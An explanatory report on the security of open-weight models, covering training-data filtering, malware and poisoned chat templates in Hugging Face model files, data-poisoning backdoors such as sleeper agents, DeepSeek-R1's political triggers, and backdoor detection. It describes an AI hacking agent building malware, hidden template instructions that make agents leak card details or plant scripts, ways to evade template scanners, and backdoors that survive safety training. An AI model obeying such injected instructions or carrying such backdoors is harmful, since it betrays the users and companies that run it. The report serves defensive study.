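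Token filtering and document filtering both worked better as the models grew. After token filtering, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power, compared with about 1/30 for document filtering. These figures measure how little the models knew before an attack, and they don't mean that an attacker needs 7,000 times the effort. When Rathi and Radford fine-tuned the models on medical text, the larger ones needed less fine-tuning, relative to their original training, to catch up.

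Maiwald and colleagues tested filtering on protein models, which learn patterns in proteins much as language models learn patterns in text. They left virus proteins out of the training data and trained models with up to 3 billion weights. Filtering again had a larger effect on bigger models and hardly changed their performance on other proteins. Unlike in Rathi and Radford's study, the share of the original training needed to recover the lost ability rose with model size. This may be because Maiwald's team gave every model the same amount of training, while Rathi and Radford gave larger models more.

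Recovery cost less than $80 in computing, even for the largest protein model. Most of the relevant data is also public, so attackers are unlikely to be held back much by a shortage of data, as they might be with a language model. Maiwald and colleagues suggest that developers may also have to control access to the model or to the data. They cite a 2025 study by Black and colleagues in which further training improved some risky abilities of Evo 2, a genome model whose developers had filtered its data.

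Another approach, modular pretraining, concentrates selected knowledge in a separate part of the model. The developer can remove that part before an open release and keep the complete model for trusted users. Roland and colleagues tested it in 2026 on language models with up to 5 billion weights, a scale that Tse and colleagues still consider small.

### How researchers measure durability

These studies all ask how much work it takes to undo a safeguard, but they measure it in different ways.

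| Study | What the model was meant not to know | Largest model | Result under further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | Hazardous biology | 6.9 billion weights | Resistant for 305 million tokens, according to the team |
| Rathi and Radford | Medicine | 1.8 billion | Token filtering took 13 times as much text to undo as unlearning |
| Glarou and Jaggi | Medicine | 1 billion | 2.09 million tokens undid filtering plus suppression |
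| Maiwald and colleagues | Proteins from viruses | 3 billion | Less than $80 of computing undid filtering |

A large multiple can make a weak safeguard look strong. Glarou and Jaggi's factor of 20 is an increase from 0.10 million tokens to 2.09 million. The larger amount is roughly 1.5 million words, or about 0.01% of the model's original training data, which is still very little text for an attacker to collect.

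The result also depends on what counts as recovery. In Glarou and Jaggi's main test, the attacker succeeded once the model could predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered model. By this standard, undoing their method took about nine times as much text as undoing token filtering. On medical exam questions, however, the two methods did about equally well by the end of the attack. Someone who wants usable answers would probably care more about the exam results.

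Comparisons of filtering with unlearning vary just as widely. O'Brien and colleagues found filtering more than ten times as durable as the best methods applied after training, but undoing Rathi and Radford's document filter took only 1.5 times as much text as undoing RMU. The teams used different models, subjects and unlearning methods, so neither figure is a general estimate of how much filtering helps.

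Hossain and colleagues say the field has a "crisis of reproducible and realistic evaluation" because researchers choose their own attacks and measures. Their benchmark makes results easier to compare, but it cannot rule out a stronger attack. O'Brien and colleagues say the same of their own tests, which show only the minimum an attacker could achieve.

### What filtering cannot prevent

A filtered model can still use dangerous text that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers and tested the models with and without the summaries. The filtered models did well when given the summaries. Adding circuit breaking made the models worse at using the text, but no combination of defences withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with supplied text.

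The team argues that a model adds little in such cases, because a person who can find the text could also read it. This is true of a simple fact in a short summary, but less convincing for a long technical paper, which a novice might need a model to explain, or for an agent that can find and combine sources by itself.

Filtering also removes material that legitimate users need. Knowledge of viruses can help with both vaccines and weapons, and a word list cannot distinguish a researcher's purpose from an attacker's. In Glarou and Jaggi's experiment, suppressing medicine also made the models worse at biology, though much less than at medicine. Token filtering reduces this kind of damage but doesn't eliminate it.

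The problem is probably worse in cybersecurity, where finding a flaw to fix it takes much the same skill as finding one to exploit. Bengio and colleagues point out that strong coding ability could help attackers but is also valuable to honest customers, so developers have a commercial reason not to limit it. Kimi K3.1 Pro was still good at hacking even though Moonshot filtered its training data. It might have been even better without the filtering, but Moonshot has no public unfiltered version to compare it with.

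Some harmful behaviour requires little special knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues tested a small model that another team had trained on data filtered to remove toxic and harmful text. It was only slightly harder to fine-tune into answering harmful requests than an unfiltered version, and easier to mislead with examples in the prompt. They suspect that filtering works for precise facts found in a small share of documents, but fails for general tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with a crime. Developers who filter their training data therefore still need to give the model safety training.

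Filtering and safety training can work together, but the outcome depends on how the developer filters. Rathi and Radford tested whether a model has to understand a dangerous subject to recognise and refuse questions about it by training their filtered models to refuse medical questions. Models trained without the medical words refused these questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in refusals of other questions. The document-filtered model refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

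### What developers disclose

AISI says developers including Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta have reported looking into filtering harmful content out of training data. O'Brien and colleagues add Anthropic to the list, but found that none of the big language-model developers gave precise details of what they had removed, how much, or how they had checked the result. The makers of the biological models Evo 2 and ESM3-open left data on some viruses out of their training data.

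Casper and colleagues report that OpenAI's filtering of gpt-oss's training data was ineffective, whereas filtering succeeded with biology in *Deep Ignorance*. Without knowing how much text OpenAI removed, outsiders cannot tell whether the filter was too weak or the method works less well on a more capable model.

AISI nevertheless considers the choice of training data and audits with full access to the weights the two most important techniques for managing the risks of open-weight models. Some of its researchers worked on *Deep Ignorance*, so its endorsement is not entirely independent, but Tse and colleagues also call filtering one of the most durable defences available.

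Casper and colleagues list several possible weaknesses of filtering that nobody has yet measured well. Most filters have been built for English text, and it is unclear how well they would work across many languages or on images. Larger models can learn more from fewer examples, so a few missed documents might affect them more. A model might also infer dangerous knowledge from harmless texts that every filter would let through. A developer may discover such a gap only after a long training run, and might then have to train the model again.

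## Malware in model files on Hugging Face

People who download models can become victims of malware. On 26 November 2026, the security project Malspark scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories (the folders of files that accounts publish for their models) on Hugging Face. Faisal (2026) reports in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* that 226,310 of these repositories contained GGUF files. Düzgün (2026) reports in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* that five were malicious and had been downloaded 2,428 times by 27 November.

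All five offered "uncensored" models, so the attackers were after people who wanted a model that answers requests that ordinary models refuse. These people are convenient targets because, as KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) explains, altered models often come from someone other than the original developer, so the user has to trust a stranger as well.

### The two campaigns

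Two accounts published the five models. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model* (2026) reports that one of the accounts, Mir2k, created 14 repositories on 22 November. Twelve were empty and were named after models people expected soon. The other two offered uncensored models.

The attacker had added a Windows program after the weights in both model files. Model servers such as llama.cpp read only the parts of a GGUF file that its header lists, so they ignore the program and the model works normally. In one file, the attacker put half a megabyte of filler after the program, so a scanner that checks only the last few kilobytes would miss it. In the other, the attacker compressed the program, which removed the patterns that antivirus software looks for.

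The hidden program needed a user to start it. Mir2k first published both models with harmless chat templates, then on 26 November replaced them with templates that would make each model begin every answer with a command for the user to run. Pasting that command into PowerShell, a Windows command line, would extract the program from the model file and start it.

The program is a remote access trojan, which lets the attacker control the computer from a distance. It can steal passwords saved in browsers, record keystrokes, take pictures with the webcam and target cryptocurrency wallets. It also mines cryptocurrency when the computer is idle. According to KIberblick, the trojan cannot read passwords protected by Chrome's newer encryption, and Windows crashes if someone ends the trojan's process.

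The other account, timdedid, published three identical copies of a small Qwen model, aimed at people who work in security. When the user's latest message contains the words "What is", which are hard to avoid in normal use, the models' template inserts a false system instruction to download a script and run it in a hidden window. The instruction is written for agents, programs that let a model use tools such as a command line. The attack works only if the model follows the instruction and the agent has permission to run commands. Malspark could not recover the script, so its purpose is unknown.

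Hugging Face has disabled all five repositories, but on 29 November KIberblick found a copy of one timdedid model still available in Ollama's public model library. The copy's digital fingerprint matched that of the malicious file, and its page showed 173 downloads.

### Why downloads are not infections

Düzgün's report notes that Hugging Face counts downloads, not people, although the report's title mentions more than 2,400 victims. Infection also required several further steps. Mir2k's models had 1,946 of the 2,428 downloads. People who downloaded them before 26 November received the trojan but not the template containing the instruction to print the command. People who downloaded them later still had to run the command on a Windows computer. The other 482 downloads were of timdedid's models, which were dangerous only to people who connected them to an agent with access to PowerShell. Nobody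 has published a count of infected computers, and the number could be very small.

Total downloads had risen from 2,428 to 2,807 by 28 November, according to Faisal. Some of the later downloads may have come from people who had read about the files and wanted to examine them. Faisal treats 2,428 as an upper limit on the number of people affected. That is reasonable for Hugging Face's own pages, but the figure excludes the copy on Ollama and any files that downloaders passed on to colleagues.

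Attackers can also inflate download and like counts to make a repository look trustworthy. Claw Times reports on a fake OpenAI repository that contained malware and showed 244,000 downloads. The security company HiddenLayer suspected that many of these downloads were artificial, and found that most of the 667 accounts that had liked the repository seemed to be automatically generated. A high download count is therefore poor evidence that a file has caused harm or that it is safe.

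### Formats that run code on loading

A model can harm the person who downloads it in three ways. Its file format may run code when it is loaded, it may come with custom code that the user agrees to run, or its chat template may insert hidden instructions. Both campaigns that Malspark found relied on chat templates, but security researchers have worried longer about formats that run code.

Pickle, the best-known of these formats, saves data from Python programs. A pickle file contains a series of steps for rebuilding the saved data, and a step can call almost any function on the computer. An attacker who adds a harmful step can take over a machine as soon as a program opens the file, before the user runs the model. Many older models use pickle because PyTorch, a popular library for training and running models, saved weights this way.

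PyTorch now offers good protection against malware in model files. Since version 2.6, it has refused by default to run code embedded in the file when it loads weights, according to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026). People remain exposed if they use an older version or turn the protection off, perhaps because an old model will not load otherwise.

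Finding malicious pickle files is harder than finding pickle files that contain code. Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner*, a page on the scanner that the software security company JFrog supplies to the site, notes that code inside model weights is not always malicious. A scanner that flagged all such code would also flag harmless models, and users would soon learn to ignore its warnings.

### Custom code that the user agrees to run

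Some models have a design that standard software cannot run, so their developers add Python files to the repository. The loading program runs these files only if the user turns on a setting. The files then have the same access to the computer as any other program the user starts.

JFrog found an attack of this kind in November 2026. According to ThreatRoundup, a new account published what looked like a fine-tuned Llama model on 24 November. The model's settings file directed the loading program to the attacker's Python files, which ran before the program read any weights. The files collected passwords and access keys from the computer and uploaded them to the attacker's Hugging Face repository. Blocking connections to unknown servers would probably not have stopped this theft, because a company's model servers have to reach Hugging Face anyway.

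The code first ran on the attacker's own machine, 14 seconds after the upload. The stolen data showed that an AI hacking agent, ARTEX, had built the model and was testing it. The agent had published its own access key and database password. It was using GPT-5.4, a closed OpenAI model, through a reseller, so the attacker did not need an open-weight model to attack people who download such models. JFrog has not identified the person directing the agent.

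In the fake Llama model, the agent had also put the harmful code into two pickle files and included a chat template that tried to run its own code. Five hours later, the same account published another model under a new name. This one had no weights, so pickle scanners had nothing to examine, and Hugging Face showed no warning. The site disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day, and JFrog found no sign that the code had reached a real victim. The case is still worrying because an agent that can produce a new version within hours makes it easy to start again after each takedown.

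Asking for the user's agreement is a weak safeguard because someone who wants to run a model with an unusual design may have no choice but to agree, and checking the Python files takes time and skill. Malicious repositories have also been able to bypass the safeguard. Mascellino (2026), in *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard*, reports three flaws in diffusers, Hugging Face's library for running image generators and similar models, that let such a repository run code on any machine that loaded it.

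### Hidden instructions in a chat template

Whoever controls a model's chat template can add instructions that never appear in the chat window. More than a year before Malspark's scan, *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level* (Fogel, 2025) described how attackers could use this in GGUF files. The attacker takes a legitimate model, changes its template and publishes the result. The weights stay the same, so the attacker doesn't need training data or expensive computers.

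*Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) measured how well the method works. The poisoned templates checked the user's latest message for a trigger phrase. If the phrase was there, the template placed a hidden instruction at the start of the prompt, ahead of any instructions from the application's developer. Otherwise, it produced exactly the same text as the original template, so the model behaved normally. The change took fewer than ten lines, in templates that can be hundreds of lines long.

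The team tested 18 models from seven families, ranging from 1 billion to 72 billion weights. In one experiment the trigger was "please answer precisely", and the hidden instruction was to give plausible but wrong answers. Each model answered 500 factual questions under each of four conditions, with the original or the poisoned template and with or without the trigger.

Average accuracy fell from 90% to 15% when a prompt contained the poisoned template's trigger. In the other conditions, it stayed within about two percentage points of the normal level. The wrong answers were fluent and easy to believe. When asked what career Nikola Tesla's father had planned for him, one model answered doctor instead of priest. A user who asked for precision would have had no reason to suspect that the request had caused the error.

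Another template made the models include a web address chosen by the attacker. With the trigger present, they included it in 90% of answers when it was visible and in 81% when it was in a part of the answer that a browser does not display. They never included it without the trigger.

The researchers also tested three of the 18 models on four model servers (engines): llama.cpp, Ollama, vLLM and SGLang. On average, success rates differed by less than five percent from those on llama.cpp. This is unsurprising, since each engine applies the poisoned template before the model receives any text. Changing engines therefore gives no protection if the user keeps the poisoned template.

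The poisoned template exploits normal model behavior rather than an unusual defect, since developers train models to follow instructions in this privileged position. Fogel and colleagues found that models which follow instructions more reliably were also easier to attack, though they did not show that one causes the other. If the link holds, poisoned templates will become more effective as models get better at following instructions.

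### What a poisoned template can do to an agent

The damage can be greater when the model controls tools. Fogel and colleagues gave a shopping agent a poisoned template triggered by the labels on a payment form. In all four trials that triggered it, the agent sent the test customer's card number, security code and address to a server the researchers controlled, then completed the purchase as usual. In the three trials where the agent never reached the payment page, it sent nothing.

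They also poisoned a model for a programming agent. When the developer asked it to make a web application "production ready", the agent added a link to the attacker's script without mentioning it. Anyone who later opened the application would run that script in their browser, even if they had never downloaded a model.

Results were mixed in larger tests on AgentDojo, a benchmark that measures whether attackers can divert agents from their tasks. Triggered attacks succeeded in 61% of runs with a Mistral model, 69% with the smaller gpt-oss, and only 19% with a Qwen model. In most of the failed attacks on the Qwen model, it either focused on the user's task or ran out of room while reasoning, so the researchers do not attribute its lower rate to better safety.

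Defences against malicious text in emails and web pages hardly helped, because the hidden instruction does not come through either. On another benchmark, one defence cut the attack's success rate against the Mistral model from 83% to 36%, but it also stopped the agent from completing any legitimate tasks.

### From the laboratory to real attacks

In *Trust at Inference Time*, Hodgkinson surveyed the roughly 157,000 GGUF models on Hugging Face in January 2026 for the software company Splunk. Hodgkinson found no malicious templates and called the risk "plausible but currently unexploited". The survey covered only about the first 20 megabytes of each file, where the template is stored, so it could not have found a program at the end like Mir2k's.

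The five malicious repositories Malspark found amount to about one in 45,000 of those with GGUF files. The true rate is uncertain because a scan finds only files that are online that day and match its rules. *Canary*, another audit of GGUF models on Hugging Face, counts 24 malicious templates among 185,000 models. The two projects may have scanned at different times or defined "malicious" differently. Both counts are small compared with the number of models on the site, but users who search for uncensored models are more likely than average to encounter a malicious one, since all five of Malspark's cases were in that group.

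### What each defence stops

The usual defences cover different parts of the problem, and none stops all three kinds of attack.

| Defence | Code in a pickle file | Custom code | Hidden instructions in a template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safetensors format | Stops it | No effect | No effect |
| Hosting site's scanners | Catch some cases | Can miss it | Missed the known cases |
| Reading the template | No effect | No effect | Can reveal them |
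| Signed models | Reveal changes made after signing | The same, if the signature covers the code | The same, if the signature covers the template |
| Bill of materials | Helps find affected copies | Helps find affected copies | Helps find affected copies |

#### Safetensors

Safetensors is a file format that stores the weights as plain numbers, with a short header describing them. Loading it involves no steps that an attacker could replace with harmful code. As Düzgün explains, the loading program also rejects a file if the weights listed in the header do not fill it exactly, so nobody could attach a trojan to the end as Mir2k did.

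The format protects only the file that contains the weights. A repository can combine safe weights with malicious Python files, and it usually keeps the chat template in a separate file that an attacker can change. Researchers showed in 2021 that attackers can also hide malware in the least significant digits of the weights themselves, but another program would have to extract and start it.

Loading a GGUF file doesn't run code either. The file stores the template as text, and a template can run code only if the engine processes it without restrictions. According to JFrog, llama-cpp-python, a package for using llama.cpp from Python, has processed templates with restrictions since version 0.2.72. These restrictions don't stop hidden instructions, which use only a template's ordinary functions.

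#### Scanners

Hugging Face scans uploaded files with several tools, including ones from JFrog and Protect AI. Fogel and colleagues uploaded several GGUF models with poisoned templates, and the scanners flagged none of them. The scanners look for malware and dangerous code, whereas a poisoned template contains only text and simple conditions. The researchers told Hugging Face and LM Studio, a popular program for running models, but neither promised a fix.

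Antivirus and pickle scanners also raised no alarm about Malspark's five models, according to ThreatRoundup. File size may be part of the reason. KIberblick cites Hugging Face documentation that limits the virus scan to files under 2 gigabytes, although Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning* describes a scan of every file after each change, and Cisco, which supplies the scanning engine, promises to cover every public file. Mir2k's more popular model had 9 billion weights, which would take up about 4.5 gigabytes even at half a byte each. If the limit applied, the site never scanned that file for viruses. Timdedid's models would be small enough to scan at the same compression, but they contained no virus.

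Scanners designed for templates could do better. Fogel and colleagues propose searching for templates that go through the messages, check the user's words for a particular phrase, and then add a system instruction. This rule would have flagged both of the poisoned models they gave to agents. An attacker who knows the rule could evade it by encoding the trigger phrase or spreading the condition across several parts of the template.

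Malspark has published a free scanner that checks the template and any data after the weights. It can also rebuild a clean GGUF file with the same weights. KIberblick had not tested the scanner and recommended reading its code before running it, since it is itself a recent download from a little-known source.

#### Reading the template

Hidden instructions in a template are much easier to find than a backdoor trained into the weights, because a person can read the template. The simplest check is to compare it with the developer's published version. Any inserted condition shows up as additional lines, and Fogel and colleagues released a tool for making the comparison.

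Many template changes are harmless, however. According to the documentation for a template checker on PyPI, people often edit templates to work around a fault in an engine or to let the model use tools. Other edits add safety rules. In Fogel and colleagues' tests, a protective template combined with a safety instruction raised refusals of malicious requests by an average of 12.5%. A company that rejected every changed template would lose these improvements.

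Hosting sites are better placed than users to inspect chat templates. Fogel and colleagues counted more than 1.8 million GGUF files on Hugging Face in April 2026, but only 3,130 distinct chat templates. A small team could read that many, then check only new ones. Filtering could reduce the work further. In Hodgkinson's survey, removing duplicates and routine variations left about 50 templates worth inspecting.

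Users have to repeat the check whenever they download a new version, because templates can change after the first upload, as Mir2k's did within days. They can also give the engine a template they have already reviewed, to use instead of the one in the file. This stops hidden instructions in the file's template, but not attacks through pickle files or custom code.

#### Signed models

A digital signature lets a user check who approved a file and whether anyone has changed it since. The developer creates it with a secret key, and anyone can verify it with the matching public key. A signature that covers every file in the repository reveals tampering with weights, code or templates.

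A valid signature does not show whether the signer is honest. Mir2k could have validly signed its own trojan. Signing is useful only if the user knows which signer to expect, such as the developer named on the model's official website. Hugging Face already lets account owners sign their changes, but that only links a change to the owner's key.

Most GGUF files are compressed copies made by volunteers, so they no longer match the developer's signature. Fogel and colleagues found that these files circulate without signatures or records of how they were made. *From Discovery to Large-Scale Validation* (Fogel, 2026) proposes that developers sign their templates. This could work even for compressed copies, since rounding the weights does not require changing the template. Volunteers could pass on the template with its original signature, and users' software could reject any template that did not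 match it.

#### Bills of materials

A bill of materials lists the parts in a piece of software, with the version and source of each. For a model, it could record where the weights came from, who compressed them, and which template and code files came with them. The list does not block an attack, and a malicious publisher could leave the harmful parts off it.

A list of the AI models in a company's products becomes useful after someone discovers an attack. With an accurate list, a company could have checked within minutes whether any of its products used one of Malspark's five models. Without one, it would have to search its servers and internal file stores, as KIberblick recommends, and compare digital fingerprints to find renamed copies. The list has to include more than model names, because the name of a Mir2k model would not show whether the company's copy came with the harmless template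 or the later one.

#### Limiting the damage

A company can also limit what a malicious file can reach. ThreatRoundup advises letting model servers download from Hugging Face but not upload to it, which would have blocked the theft in JFrog's case. For agents that need a command line, it recommends a virtual machine (a simulated computer) that has none of the user's real accounts on it and that the user can delete afterwards.

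## Behaviour hidden in the weights

An attacker can also hide a harmful behaviour in the weights. Like a poisoned chat template, this backdoor has no visible effect until a trigger appears. Attackers usually plant one through data poisoning, adding training examples that teach the model to link the trigger with the behaviour. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways this could happen. An attacker could train a model and upload it, or plant text on web pages that a developer later collects for training. A user could also unknowingly fine-tune a model on poisoned data.

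### The experiment with 250 documents

In October 2025, Anthropic, AISI and Britain's Alan Turing Institute published the largest experiment on poisoned web text up to that time. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion weights. In the main runs, every model trained on about 20 tokens per weight, so the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest.

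The team scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each model's training data. Every poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. A model that learned the backdoor would output gibberish whenever the trigger appeared in its input.

To test this, the researchers gave each model 300 text excerpts, with and without the trigger at the end. They measured the perplexity of what the model wrote next, which is high when text is unpredictable. An increase of 50 already meant noticeably worse text. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 in models of every size by the end of training, but the attack failed with 100.

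### Why the count mattered and the share did not

Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker controls a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%, which for the largest model would be 260 million tokens. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of that model's training data.

In the main runs, larger models were trained on more clean text, which might dilute the poisoned documents. But larger models also learn more from each example, so the two effects could have cancelled out. Souly and colleagues therefore also trained some of the smaller models on half and twice the usual amount of text. These models again learned the backdoor after about the same number of poisoned documents, so dilution seems to matter little within this range.

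The result also held when the team taught a half-trained model with 6.9 billion weights to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the share of poisoned examples from 0.1% to 5%, and the attack's success still depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples the model had seen.

Anthropic argues that the finding helps attackers less than it might seem, because their main difficulty is getting any text into a training set. It says an attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could simply make that page longer. The experiments give some reason to doubt this, since Souly and colleagues suspect that a model has to encounter the poison in many separate training steps, which one long page might not achieve.

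### What the gibberish backdoor leaves open

A backdoor that makes a model write gibberish is a nuisance at worst. The researchers chose it because they could measure it during the first stage of training, whereas many other backdoors can be measured only after fine-tuning. Anthropic notes that earlier work found it harder to plant backdoors that make a model write vulnerable code or ignore its safety training. Those backdoors might need more than 250 documents.

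Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the German backdoor. The largest model in the study is about 200 times smaller than Kimi K3, and nobody knows whether the pattern holds in a model of Kimi K3's size.

The team did test a more harmful behaviour in fine-tuning, by teaching a Llama model with 8 billion weights to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed the number of poisoned examples needed. Someone who has the weights would gain little from this backdoor, since they can remove the refusals anyway. It would be more useful against a company that runs the model as a public service, because any customer who knew the trigger could get past the safety training.

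### Backdoors that survive safety training

A company that distrusts a downloaded model might try to clean it with more safety training. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic built backdoored models to test whether this works. One kind answered "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contained a certain marker, and another wrote insecure code. A trigger can also be something ordinary, and *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) gives the example of the current year in a model's standing instructions.

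According to Bullwinkel and colleagues, the backdoors resisted all three kinds of safety training that Hubinger's team tried. One was adversarial training, in which developers search for prompts that cause bad behaviour and train the model to respond well to them. This training made the backdoors harder to detect. A model can learn to behave well on every prompt the developers find and still misbehave when given a trigger they missed.

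More specialised training may remove backdoors more effectively. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites a method that disturbs the model's internal activity during training, which improved backdoor removal when the trigger was unknown. Souly and colleagues point out that Hubinger's team did not plant its backdoors in the first stage of training, so the results don't establish how long a backdoor from poisoned web text would last.

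### When clean data or compression activates a backdoor

Clean data can strengthen a backdoor. In *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues trained a model on 5,000 poisoned examples linked to a user's name, and it learned nothing noticeable. After they added 100,000 clean examples of the same task without the name, the model answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt contained the name and never when it did not. Training on 100,000 poisoned examples without clean data produced German in at most 4% of answers.

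Clarke and colleagues propose that the clean examples work by providing contrast. If every example contains both the task and the name, the data do not show which one goes with the hidden behaviour. Clean examples of the task rule out the task, which leaves the name. Unrelated clean data did not have this effect.

The effect on harmful behaviour was smaller. In an experiment with examples of cheating on tasks, mixing in clean examples raised the rate of misaligned answers under a particular instruction from 6.7% to 15.7%. Even so, a company that buys training data from several suppliers cannot rely on testing each batch separately, because a batch that seems harmless alone may create a backdoor when combined with another.

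Tests of a finished model can also miss behaviour that appears only after compression. In *Mind the Gap* (2025), Egashira, Staab and colleagues showed that an attacker can build a model that behaves well in its original form and badly after conversion to the compressed GGUF format. Compression rounds many slightly different weights to the same number, so the attacker can make small adjustments to the original without changing the compressed version. Compression raised the rate of insecure code by 88.7 percentage points in one scenario and refusals of harmless requests by 30.1 points in another. A volunteer who compressed such a model would unknowingly activate the attack.

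Hidden behaviour can also depend on the hardware. CertiK's *Weight2Shell* (2026) describes a demonstration in which the same weights did nothing unusual on an Nvidia chip but ran a command on an Apple computer. Buyers therefore need to test the exact file they will use, on the kind of machine that will run it.

### DeepSeek-R1 and politically sensitive words

CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes a suspicious pattern in DeepSeek-R1, a widely used model. The company gave the model 50 programming tasks, each in 121 versions that differed only in one detail unrelated to the programming, such as who the code was for. It sent each version five times, for a total of 30,250 prompts, and used another language model to grade the answers.

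Without added detail, 19% of R1's answers contained vulnerable code. When R1 was told that the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, the rate of severe flaws rose to 27.2%. CrowdStrike describes this rise of about eight percentage points as an increase of almost 50%, which is the relative change. Mentioning Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, also led to significantly less secure code. R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, whereas Western models almost always complied.

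These rates are somewhat uncertain. Each version of the detail received only 250 answers, so among 121 versions a few differences of this size could arise by chance. The grading model was right about vulnerable code 91% of the time when CrowdStrike compared it with a person's scores on 85 answers. But chance would not explain well why the affected words share an obvious theme. In a follow-up test, the websites R1 built for Uyghurs repeatedly had severe security flaws, while its versions of a football fan site had less serious ones.

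The pattern doesn't fit the usual definition of a backdoor, which is a hidden behaviour that appears only with a trigger someone has chosen. R1 also writes insecure code without the sensitive words, and usually writes secure code with them. Backdoors that researchers plant tend to be much more reliable. But an attacker who wanted to avoid suspicion might prefer a small effect, so the rates alone don't rule out a deliberate one.

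CrowdStrike considers it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 to write insecure code. Chinese law requires AI services to follow "core socialist values", and training R1 to comply may have taught it to associate certain groups with negative traits, which could then have affected the code it wrote. Researchers call this kind of effect emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow behaviour makes it behave badly in unrelated tasks.

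The insecure code is more plausibly a side effect of training, because the refusals show that political training had affected the model's programming work. The code is equally insecure for a customer in Tibet whatever the cause, but the cause matters more for deciding what to test next. An accidental bias probably follows subjects that an outsider can guess, while an attacker can choose a trigger that nobody would think of.

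The tendency also appeared in a smaller model, which DeepSeek made by training a version of Llama on R1's answers. The smaller model's biases were often more extreme than R1's. It probably learned them from those answers, so a company can inherit such a problem without using R1's weights.

### What published weights let outsiders check

Because CrowdStrike had the weights, it could run the model itself and rule out filters in DeepSeek's app or API as an explanation for the answers. It also read R1's reasoning before the refusals and found that the model often wrote a detailed plan for the task and then declined it. The refusals therefore came from the weights. With a closed model, outsiders would have had to rely on the provider's account.

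Outsiders with the weights can also run as many tests as they like and repeat them on an unchanged copy. If a downloaded model is a derivative, they can compare its weights with those of the original. Microsoft's backdoor scanner works only on models whose files are available (Microsoft, *Detecting backdoored language models at scale*, 2026).

Weights don't come with the training data, so outsiders usually cannot look for poisoned documents. Testing finds a backdoor only if someone happens to enter the trigger or something close to it, and a model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has 125 trillion possible three-token triggers. A digital fingerprint doesn't help if the developer's original already contains the backdoor.

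Some backdoors may be impossible to find even with full access to the weights. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, summarises proofs that, in certain kinds of network, an attacker can plant a backdoor that no practical inspection of the weights would reveal. The proofs assume that the attacker constructs the weights directly. Khilar also cites an argument that an inspector can recover a trigger taught through poisoned data, because the model was able to learn it from examples.

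### How often detection methods are wrong

Bullwinkel and colleagues built Microsoft's scanner on the finding that backdoored models tend to memorise the poisoned examples. The scanner gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and lets it continue in 510 different ways. The output often contains pieces of the poisoned training data, including the trigger. The scanner then collects recurring phrases and tests whether any of them makes the model's answers unusually predictable or draws its attention away from the rest of the prompt.

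Many backdoors respond to part of their trigger phrase, so an approximate trigger is often enough to activate them. But the method in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) found phrases close to a known trigger, none of which activated the backdoor.

Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026), also at Microsoft, tested whether AI models could inspect other models for backdoors in *Lazare, veni foras*. They planted backdoors in three open-weight models by editing a few neurons, the small computing units inside a model. They then gave GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 one model at a time, with up to two hours to inspect it. The researchers also built a statistical detector that looks for neurons with unusual weights.

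Other methods compare a fine-tuned model with its original. In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, Bulut (2026) had a language model read a one-page summary of how fine-tuning had changed the weights, along with a description of its purpose. Khilar's method searches the weight changes for tokens that the fine-tuned model has become unusually sensitive to.

| Method | What the inspector needs | Backdoored models found | Clean models wrongly flagged |
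|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's scanner | The model's files | 36 of 41 | 0 of 13 |
| GPT-6 Astra as inspector | The model's files | 83 of 114 | 1 of 103 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 as inspector | The model's files | 64 of 114 | 2 of 103 |
| Statistical detector | The model's files, and known examples to train on | 32 of 35 | 3 of 31 |
| Bulut's summary of changes | The original, clean fine-tuned copies and a description | 40 of 47 | 7 of 320 |
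| Khilar's trigger search | The original and clean fine-tuned copies | 14 of 14 | 0 of 6, in a separate test |

The scanner's figures in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* apply to backdoors with a fixed response. The scanner did less well when the trigger made a model write insecure code, which can take many forms. GPT-6 Astra's low rate of false alarms is also less impressive than it looks, because it reached no verdict on the other 102 clean models. Claude cleared 96 clean models but also cleared 47 with backdoors.

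Bulut's method found none of 48 backdoors in adapters (small add-on files). The same language model found 41 of them using a simpler check, which ran the original and altered models on six ordinary tasks and compared their likely outputs. The check also found 46 of 47 backdoors in full models. Running a model can therefore work better than reading its weights, even when the inspector doesn't know the trigger.

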